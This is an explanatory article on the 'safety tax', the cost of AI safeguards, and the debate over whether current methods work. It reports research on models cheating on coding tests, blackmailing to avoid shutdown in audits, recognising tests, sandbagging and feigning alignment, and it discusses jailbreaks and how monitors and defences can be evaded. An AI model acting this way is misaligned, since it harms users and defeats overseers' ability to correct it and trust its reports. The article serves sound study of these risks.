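# The safety tax: do existing AI safety measures work when developers pay for them?

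## What the safety tax is and what it pays for

The safety tax is the extra computing power, staff time and money that developers spend to make an AI system safe, plus the resulting delay and lost performance, compared with building a system that does the same work without safety measures. Researchers also call it the alignment tax. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers intend.

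Suppose a company has just trained a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. Before releasing it, the company spends more compute teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it adds a smaller model to catch whatever the training misses. The smaller model also blocks some harmless questions from students and doctors, who complain. Testing the protections delays the launch by several weeks, and a competitor that skipped all these steps releases its model first. How much harm did the company prevent, and would its protections hold against someone determined to get around them?

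### Where the idea came from

The safety tax includes developer time, extra compute and weaker performance as well as money, according to an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it for safety (train it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples), which assumes that some loss is inevitable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how hard a technique is to implement. The narrow usage suits a researcher comparing training methods, but a company deciding what to release also has to account for time, compute and money, in addition to the lost capability, or performance tax.

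Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought of the safety tax mainly as extra time. In a 2017 entry, now on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*, he compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that cuts every corner and one that hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He argued that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. His evidence came from other kinds of engineering. He noted that NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, and that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These analogies make it plausible that the tax is above zero, but they can't establish how large it is for a language model.

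The term spread through Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, according to the essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wrote that avoiding an unsafe AI system is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that what matters is how much one has to give up. He also distinguished two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, which the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, describes as persuading individual companies or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to lower it through research that lets developers make a system safe without giving up much.

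If the safety tax is zero, making a system safe requires no sacrifice, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe one. The tax is at its maximum when making a system safe destroys all of its usefulness, which leaves only a choice between an unsafe system and no system. According to LessWrong's entry, the real tax is likely to fall somewhere between these extremes.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to working language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. To test the general worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, they gave models the same tasks with and without a long introductory text of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They also allowed for an alignment "bonus", in which the better-behaved model does better work. A few months later, OpenAI's *Training language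 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) said the tax matters in practice because developers might never adopt a technique that carries a high one.

Comparing the safety tax of two techniques means little unless both make the model equally safe. If one technique lowers a model's score on a reasoning test by one point and another lowers it by five, the first may have the smaller tax only because it leaves the model far less safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the capability cost as what a model loses in reaching a stated safety target, such as a maximum rate of rule-breaking on a given test.

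### Three ways of paying

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, divided the safety tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the turn of 2023. A performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment, and Leike suggests converting it into the extra compute needed to recover the lost performance. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike calls this a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

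A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate its answers. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that work would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so this part of the tax need not grow in proportion to the model's size.

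The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one that is aligned enough to release. OpenAI needed about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, it could get a pretty good model in three months by reusing data and code.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same distinctions in terms of competition, asking whether a safe system can match an unsafe one on performance, cost and date. These distinctions matter most when developers compete. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, and Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. A monopolist would also face pressure, though less of it, because weaker models are worth less to customers and each day of delay means lost revenue.

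Some safeguards are hard to classify under this scheme. A detector that reads every request uses compute for as long as the service runs, and the amount grows with the number of users, so it resembles neither a one-time development expense nor a lower test score. False refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, are easier to classify, though standard benchmarks mostly miss them. Leike counts them as a performance tax because the model has failed at the customer's task.

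### What a developer can buy

Developers are trying to prevent misuse, such as a person asking a model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. They are also trying to prevent harmful behaviour that no user asked for, where the model pursues an aim its developer did not intend or takes damaging steps towards a goal it was given. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concentrates on severe cases of both: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or conduct AI research autonomously.

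Safety training changes the model's own behaviour and addresses both threats. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good conduct, including refusals. They then have people compare its answers, and use those preferences as a reward signal in further training. Increasingly, another AI system does the comparing, guided by written principles. The trained model tends to decline dangerous requests and to act as intended when it works alone. But it still contains the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who can retrain it may be able to remove the refusals. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. But the biology that might help someone modify a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines, so this measure, too, makes the model less useful.

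A classifier is a smaller automated detector that reads requests, answers or both, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Developers use classifiers mainly against misuse, but they can also use them to look for signs that a model is behaving deceptively. The cheapest way to build one is to instruct an existing language model to judge each text, but this is expensive to run at scale and slows the service down. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to make and usually runs faster. A probe, a very simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, is the cheapest to run. The developer must choose how strict to make any classifier, because a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

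With restricted access, the developer controls who can use the model. It might verify customers' identities, release a new model to a small group before the public, or reserve a version with fewer safeguards for approved users, such as medical researchers who need to discuss the properties of pathogens. This addresses misuse but does very little about a model that misbehaves of its own accord, since a trustworthy customer can encounter that as easily as anyone. Restricting access disadvantages people who are denied it and those who must hand over personal details to get it, and the developer loses sales. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access to that model.

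Monitoring covers more than the single exchange that a classifier checks. Automated systems, backed by human reviewers, examine what a model does and writes over a whole task, or what a customer has asked for over weeks. For many models, they also examine the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Monitoring can therefore detect a user who splits a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces, or a model that is planning something its developer would not want. The developer can then stop the task, close the account or, in severe cases, notify the police. Human review is slow and expensive, and keeping records of conversations intrudes on users' privacy.

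Containment limits what a model can reach. A developer may run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no internet access, or require a person's approval before it executes code. The developer may also cap how long the model works unattended. These limits matter most when the threat is the model itself, because they don't depend on the model behaving well. They are also most restrictive where the model would be most useful. An agent with no internet access, for example, can't book a flight or fix a live website. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers, describes sandboxing as an effective way to limit harm that also limits the tasks a system can carry out.

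### When a safeguard "works"

People who say a safeguard works may mean different things. The weakest claim is that harm becomes less frequent in ordinary use. A developer can check this by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers before and after the safeguard is added. For harm that comes from accidents or idle curiosity, the drop in that count is close to the right measure.

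The block rate is much less informative about a determined attacker. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, a person who asks once will almost certainly fail, but a person who tries 500 variations has a more than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each try has the same independent chance. Christiano had this gap in mind when he wrote that software that works "well enough" often stops doing so once an adversary appears. The useful measure against an adversary is how much time, skill and money it takes to get past the safeguard.

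A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so whoever finds one can reuse it without repeating the search, or pass it on. A developer may therefore worry more about a universal jailbreak that took a long search to find than about a quick success on a single question.

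Developers look for such failures by red-teaming, which means attacking their own safeguards or inviting others to do so. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least the advantages a real attacker would have, so that the results err on the side of caution. A failed attack is still weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that what red-teamers find can depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available, and that risks may be high even when a test finds nothing.

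Calling a system robustly safe is a stronger claim still. It means that harm stays unlikely even when someone tries hard to cause it or when one of the safeguards fails. A safeguard can fail without an attacker. For example, safety training may leave a model with an unwanted aim, and in a robustly safe system, monitoring or containment would still prevent the damage. Robust safety therefore depends on the model and its safeguards together, and developers pursue it by layering several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 comparison of AI systems' security, recommends text filters only as one part of a broader set of safeguards.

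If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of the others, about one in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same disguise fools every layer, one in ten still gets through. A second classifier that learned from the same examples as the first may therefore add very little protection, while combining safeguards of different kinds can add more. In the earlier example of an attacker with 500 tries, if monitoring leads the developer to close the account after ten, the chance of success drops below 10 percent. The attacker could open another account, but identity checks make that harder.

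Robustness also has to be judged alongside false refusals. A developer could stop every jailbreak by making the model refuse every request, but the safety tax would then be the system's entire value.

Even a good measure of attackers' effort does not show how much harm is prevented. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate this harm by combining test results with experts' judgements about who might attack, with what resources and for how long. The same filter may prevent a great deal of harm if most would-be attackers give up after an hour, but almost none if the danger comes mainly from a few who have months to spend.

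## Three answers to whether paying is enough

Researchers who agree on how to measure a safeguard still disagree about what more money would achieve. Some think present methods are good enough for present AI systems, and that developers with weak protections haven't invested enough. Others think no amount of spending on these methods would make a system robustly safe, at least once it becomes more capable than people. A third group focuses on price, because a company can't benefit from an effective method that it finds too expensive to adopt. Many people hold parts of more than one view. Much of the disagreement comes from having different systems in mind: a chatbot on sale today, a model that can do the work of a human expert, or a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

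### Present methods work if developers invest in them

FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies AI risks, makes the boldest claim about misuse. After comparing how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and other leading developers were already running defences against each class in their products. The strongest safeguards had taken more than a year of steady investment, but a developer with weaker ones could improve them the same way without a scientific breakthrough. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, which covers only attacks that some developers can already withstand.

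FAR.AI's claim implies that the gap between developers should narrow once the weaker ones spend more and copy what works. If a developer adopted every known defence and the same attacks still succeeded, that would be strong evidence against it. FAR.AI acknowledges that its tests, which covered a representative set of attacks, can't certify any model as secure. The tests support the claim that the weakest developers could do much better, but they are less informative about whether the best developers have done enough, and they don't address models that cause harm without anyone asking them to.

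Jan Leike, who previously worked at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes an optimistic case about that other kind of harm. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, he describes how nervous he was a year earlier, when developers were expanding their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Several of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about the danger, which he now says didn't age well.

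Leike changed his mind largely because of automated audits, in which an AI auditor places a model in an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A separate AI judge scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike thinks the most important lesson is how simple the fixes were. A small team wrote some example conversations and training prompts, and generated data for the reward signal, to stop models from harming people in pursuit of a goal. That behaviour almost disappeared from the audits from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

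A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that one training dataset made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and removed it. The final model was less aware of tests and better behaved, which suggests that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. Still, Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and they didn't show how models would behave in use. By September 2026, AI companies' struggles to control their agents had been in the news for months, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

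Some researchers are more confident than Leike. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. His main premise is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training a new model is so expensive and progress has been so smooth. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, which is still an enormous risk.

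### Catching the failures that training leaves behind

Anthropic has a plan for more capable models that assumes ordinary training will sometimes fail. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by an Anthropic researcher, compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan covers early artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI with the ability of a human expert in at least some important fields.

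The developer trains the model with existing methods and audits it during training in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal activity, attacking it, and prompting it so that it drops its usual role as an assistant. If the developer finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. After release, monitoring gives the developer more chances to catch a problem and repeat the process.

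The plan rests on four premises:

- Existing techniques can adequately align early AGI, at least under ideal circumstances.
- An ordinary attempt to do so could still go wrong.
- Researchers won't soon understand alignment well enough to predict which attempts will fail.
- If a model is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time.

The essay's author doesn't trust any single test, but expects half a dozen well-built ones to catch any plausible early AGI with dangerous aims. On this view, the developer should need fairly few attempts to produce a model that passes, and that model should very likely be safe.

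Some evidence supports these premises. In one trial, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's aims that ordinary testing would have missed. Anthropic also caught partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks and reduced the cheating with ordinary changes to training. The essay's author adds that hardly any naturally occurring misalignment so far has clearly been impossible to detect with thorough testing. This last point is weaker than it seems, because nobody would know about a case that every test had missed.

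Repeated training attempts also make passing the tests weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 1 percent of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has only about a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. But if just one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, a model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned. A long series of failures suggests that the developer is in the second situation, so success on the fiftieth attempt is much less reassuring than success on the second. Anthropic expects that a full set of excellent tests might remain reliable over thousands of attempts, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of attempts could be too many.

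The plan could also be very expensive, since each failure may force the developer to throw away much of a costly training run. It works only if competitors and regulators leave enough time to repeat the training. Some of the tests also work better when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, but models' reasoning may not keep doing so. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

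Neither Leike nor the bumpers essay claims that current methods would work on a superintelligence. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Both express the hope that a trustworthy model with roughly human ability could take over much of the research needed for the next stage. One reader of Leike's post objected that copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists correct one another partly because they work independently and make different mistakes, and a field that relied on one model would lose much of that protection.

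### Barak's middle position

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, agrees that steady engineering makes AI safer but doubts that it will do so fast enough. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, from January 2025, he treats safety as an ability that improves as developers put more resources into it. Customers will demand some of that improvement because they want reliable agents, but markets and institutions adapt slowly. Barak points out that commercial aviation, where everyone had strong reasons to prevent crashes, took about 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. AI developers have much less time, and their systems can fail in far more ways than an aeroplane.

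Barak therefore wants developers to reserve a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power for safety research, monitoring and other protections. He thinks detecting dangerous users matters more than refusing their requests, because repeated attempts help an attacker get past refusals but also make detection more likely. But he also wants models to follow their instructions even when an adversary controls part of what they read, and he admits nobody knows how to do this.

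A year later, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but that the stakes had risen faster. He was encouraged that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, since this allows developers to use some models to monitor others. He disagreed with those who expect an automated researcher to solve alignment. He thought progress depends more on many rounds of experiments and large amounts of computing power than on one clever idea, and that developers will keep using AI for riskier work in the meantime.

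By December 2026, Barak had become more pessimistic and had moved far from the claim that security is a choice. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Barak now thinks people will lose control of AI on the current path, and his hopes depend on a limit to how fast AI advances. He still expects investment to make models safer, but he no longer expects it to keep up with AI progress without a slowdown.

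### Why present methods might never be enough

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than speed. In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published one of the most detailed critiques. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In these documents, a company explains which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The three did not claim to speak for all of MIRI.

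They argued that attackers adapt faster than developers can close the gaps. They wrote that jailbreak protections tend to collapse within days or minutes of a model's release, and they saw no principled reason for this to change. Since attackers look for the route that works, blocking 99 percent of possible routes may still stop only 1 percent of attacks. FAR.AI's later tests, in which two of four models resisted every attack, count against the claim that safeguards always collapse quickly, but the tests don't show how those models would fare against more skilled or better-funded attackers.

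Collman and his co-authors also argue that developers can't show their measures are sufficient. A test reveals only what the testers got out of a model, and other people may later get more with better prompts or further training. A capable model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, yet developers often use such scores to decide that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards.

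According to the critique, developers should estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. They would need to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it, and failing to protect against it. A developer with an independent 90 percent chance of success at each of these three steps would succeed at all of them only 73 percent of the time. None of the five frameworks included a process for making such estimates. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop.

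One example is AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic's framework called for a compelling case that the company had not left out any substantial threat. But Anthropic also said in the framework that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that when a danger is poorly understood, a developer should make its risk estimate more uncertain, not leave the danger out. They expect people to dispute any numbers a developer publishes, and think this is a good reason to publish them.

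Their review shows that the frameworks didn't prove the safeguards sufficient, but one would have to test the safeguards to show that they are inadequate, because a missing estimate can't show that. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), which considers a rule that would let a company release a model only after convincing outside auditors that it was safe. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under great pressure to approve the model. If Westover is right, spending more on existing tests won't produce the missing proof.

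### Why success today may not last

Current methods could fail on stronger models even if they work well today. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He explains why he is still very worried in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025.

When a current model misbehaves, people can usually read what it did, recognise the mistake and train the model differently. This becomes much harder once a model's work is too complicated for people to check, and it also becomes harder if models learn to hide their aims. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning and showed their misalignment in fake scenarios. Hubinger sees no reason to expect more capable models to be as easy to catch.

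He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. A model that does well at such tasks may learn to gather money and influence, since these help with almost any goal. If it also learns to plan over long periods, it might pretend to share its developer's aims so that training rewards its good behaviour without changing its real aims. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this path a 20–25 percent chance of being catastrophic. In late 2025, he still thought it the most worrying path, and one that developers had barely encountered because they had done little training of this kind.

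Hubinger's argument is mainly a reason not to assume that today's training will keep working. He still recommends research: studying models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, finding ways to read models' internal activity, and developing methods for overseeing systems smarter than people.

MIRI draws a much stronger conclusion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said in an October 2026 interview that he puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 50 percent. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and encourage specialised ones instead, for example in cancer research (IBTimes UK, *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*).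 He would rather prevent general-purpose systems from being built than pay for better ways to control them.

Others who share much of this pessimism think developers need more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late November 2026 that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that this would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

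These pessimists predict that new attacks will eventually defeat each new defence, that developers will keep discovering abilities their tests missed, and that good behaviour will become less reliable as models become too capable for humans to check. The most serious prediction is also the hardest to test, because it concerns systems that nobody has built. MIRI could be right about superintelligence even if FAR.AI is right that developers can make today's chatbots much harder to misuse.

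### Why the price may decide

Even a method that works prevents no harm if developers won't pay for it. Suppose a safeguard would add 20 percent to a company's running costs, but the company will accept only 5 percent. Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and lowering it. A law, pressure from customers or an agreement with competitors could get the company to accept 20 percent, or researchers could find a way to provide the same protection for 5 percent. Lowering the tax also makes it easier to get developers to pay it, because a safeguard that adds 12 percent needs much less political support than one that adds 20.

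Competition may keep developers' willingness to pay low. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a mathematical model of rivals who each divide their spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety determines the chance of a disaster, while spending on performance determines how well each rival competes. A careful developer therefore loses ground to a careless one. The model assumes that safety and performance compete for the same money, which isn't always true. For example, customers may prefer a more reliable agent, in which case the extra revenue covers part of the tax.

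Anthropic's record suggests that a developer may voluntarily pay a good deal for safety and still hesitate to promise more. Amodei has defended the company by listing decisions that cost it money, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay in releasing its Mythos model. Mowshowitz, who recounts Amodei's exchange with his critic Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost. Calvin points out that the company's latest scaling policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. A company may find it easier to accept the known cost of a delay than to make an open-ended promise that its competitors haven't made. According to Understanding AI, some company leaders signalled in September 2026 that they would slow down, especially if their rivals did the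 same.

Stuart Russell, a professor and AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but won't arrive without regulation. In his view, companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, estimates that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent, Transformer reported. Both therefore expect more from strengthening the will to invest in safety than from leaving the decision to each company.

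### How the required spending may change

The required safety tax may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) expresses this tax as S(C)/C, where C is a technology's level of capability and S(C) is the level of safety it needs at that point. Both are measured by the total investment required to reach them.

Suppose a developer has invested $10 billion in capability and needs $1 billion of safety work, which is a tax of 10 percent. Its investment in capability then grows to $100 billion. If the earlier safety work solved the problem for good, $1 billion is still enough and the tax falls to 1 percent. If the need for safety work grows at the same rate as capability investment, the tax stays at 10 percent. If stronger models create harder problems and the developer needs $50 billion of safety work, the tax rises to 50 percent.

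Fire-resistant building materials are close to a permanent solution, since builders can use them repeatedly at little extra cost. Computer security is a continuing expense, because new software creates new weaknesses. Most technologies probably combine the two. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low at first, when a technology is too weak to do much damage, and to peak later, when developers must pay both to discover safety measures and to apply them. Once the research is done, they pay only to apply them. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

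He considers the height of this peak the most important factor in whether developers can coordinate to pay. If the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, they should manage fairly easily, but if safety ever requires 1,000 times as much investment as capability, they will need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to pay for than a gradual one, especially if capability advances in large jumps. A short peak may be easier to accept than a long one. The long-run level also matters, because competition has more time to reduce what developers pay if the tax is permanent.

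Safety comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might tolerate. When engineers understand a technology well, the curves lie close together, because adding a backup system can often cut the risk further. For AI, the curves may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. A budget that looks generous under one estimate of the difficulty might therefore be far too small under another.

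Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate the real curve for AI, so his model can't show who is right, but it clarifies the disagreement. FAR.AI's claim is about the low end of the curve, where current chatbots are and where the best developers have already shown what a given level of protection requires. MIRI is concerned with the far end, where it thinks present methods can't make AI acceptably safe, however many resources developers put into them. A developer that readily accepts today's safety tax may still refuse it when the tax is at its peak.

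### Paying only where the risk is greatest

In a June 2026 post, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen suggests that developers could afford very expensive measures by reserving them for the small share of tasks that might lead to catastrophe. For such a task, a developer might have several carefully vetted models check each step, or use a slower model that is easier to understand.

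Suppose that 1 percent of tasks are risky and that handling each of them safely costs ten times as much as usual. If all tasks normally cost the same, the total cost rises by 9 percent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09). In Gooen's own example, one task in a thousand needs safe handling at 100 times the usual cost, and the total rises by about 10 percent.

The saving depends on knowing which tasks are risky. The table shows what happens in the first example when the developer is less certain.

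| How the developer chooses tasks | Rise in total cost | Risky tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the risky 1% perfectly | 9% | 100% |
| Catches 90% of risky tasks, but also flags 5% of harmless ones | 53% | 90% |
| Picks 1% of tasks at random | 9% | 1% |
| Treats every task as risky | 900% | 100% |

In the second row, harmless tasks account for most of the added cost because they far outnumber the risky ones. The added cost is almost six times what it would be with perfect identification, and the developer still misses a tenth of the risky tasks. An attacker would try to make a dangerous task look like one of the missed ones, and a misaligned model might wait for a task that nobody was checking.

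Gooen's answer is to design work so that the critical steps stand out. Companies give only a few trusted people direct access to the bank account, and everyone else has to ask. An AI developer could likewise let ordinary agents prepare a change to an important database but allow only a more expensive, carefully vetted agent to carry it out. The developer then doesn't need to guess which tasks are risky, as long as every dangerous action has to go through the vetted agent.

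This is harder when risky work is a large share of the total. Gooen counts the development of new AI models among the critical tasks, and one of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. If risky tasks made up 26 percent of all work, handling them at ten times the usual cost would raise the total cost by 234 percent. Gooen accepts that the proposal would fail if risk turned out to be spread widely, though he doesn't expect this. The proposal also assumes that the expensive treatment works, which MIRI would dispute for a superintelligence.

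If cost determines which safeguards developers adopt, most developers should adopt the cheap ones, while expensive ones should remain rare or weaken under competition unless governments require them. Concentrating the cost should make some expensive safeguards more common.

### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Evidence about current systems can help to settle several of these disputes:

1. How much capability does safety training cost, and does the good behaviour it produces last outside the tests? Leike expects simple fixes to keep working on models that people can still understand, while Hubinger warns that the real difficulty begins after that.
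2. How much do filters cost to run, and how long do they withstand someone who keeps trying? Collman and his co-authors expected them to fail almost at once.
3. Do some developers have stronger safeguards because they invested more, as FAR.AI believes, or because they have advantages that others can't easily buy or copy?
4. Can developers distinguish dangerous users from legitimate ones without shutting out too many of the latter? Restricted access depends on this, much as Gooen's proposal depends on recognising dangerous tasks.
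5. Do monitoring and containment still work as models become more capable? Anthropic's bumpers need them to hold at least until AI reaches the level of human experts.
6. Does published research give a fair picture of how well safety measures work? If researchers report failures more readily than successes, present methods may be better than they appear.

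## What safety training costs in capability, and what it buys

Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned most of its skills. They collect harmful requests and write or generate the response they want for each one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to raise the probability the model assigns to each word of those responses. It typically goes through the whole collection several times. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the algorithm raises the probability of the model's own responses that earn a high reward.

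The model uses the same parameters to solve equations, write code and decline to help with a bomb, so nudging them to make refusals more likely can also make it worse at algebra. The training examples may also teach unintended lessons. If every example contains two sentences of thinking and then a refusal, the model may learn to think briefly about everything, or to refuse any request that resembles an example. Developers limit the damage by penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour and by mixing ordinary tasks into the training.

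To measure what remains of the damage, researchers give the model the same capability test twice:

performance tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model scores 60 on a capability test before safety training and 55 after, the safety tax is five points. If it scores 62 after, the tax is minus two. Some papers, including *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), record any gain as a tax of zero, but a negative number preserves the size of the gain.

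### When safety and capability pull apart

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, uses geometry to explain why some safety training costs a lot of capability and some costs almost none. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another direction makes the model better at a task such as reasoning. Because developers penalise drift, training can move the point only a limited distance. The largest possible gain in safety is then

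ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔS is the gain in safety, ΔC is the change in capability, B is the greatest distance the point can move, and α is the angle between the two directions.

If the safety and capability directions are at right angles, training can move the full distance B toward safety without changing capability. If the angle is 120 degrees, the directions partly oppose each other. A developer who cares only about safety then gains B in safety and loses 0.5B in capability. One who refuses to lose any capability still gains 0.87B in safety, so giving up 13 percent of the safety gain removes the entire tax. At 170 degrees, avoiding any capability loss leaves only 17 percent of the safety gain.

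Safety and capability can improve together when the angle α is below 90 degrees. At zero degrees, the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so both rise, although Young describes this as the case in which every safety gain reduces capability. That reduction is unavoidable at 180 degrees. Young's "tax rate", which is cos² α with only one capability, is the same at both angles because squaring removes the sign.

Young also divides the tax rate into a part that should shrink as models grow and a part that remains at any size. The first part arises because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap a little. Larger models have less of this overlap. The second part comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for example, may draw on the same skills, in which case making the model larger would not separate them. Young did not test this, but researchers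 could do so by measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes and checking whether it keeps falling or levels off. The theory also describes small changes and average behaviour, and Young expects a higher tax for safety against determined attackers.

### The early bonus

The first measurements were encouraging. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put their long introductory text in front of each task, and large models did about as well as they did without it. The experiment changed the models' input but not their parameters, so it couldn't show how training would affect performance.

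In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences, and the model then did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers then mixed in pretraining data, so that with each update towards the preferred answers, the model also practised predicting the kind of ordinary text it had originally learned from. This recovered much of the loss but not all of it, and people liked the answers just as much.

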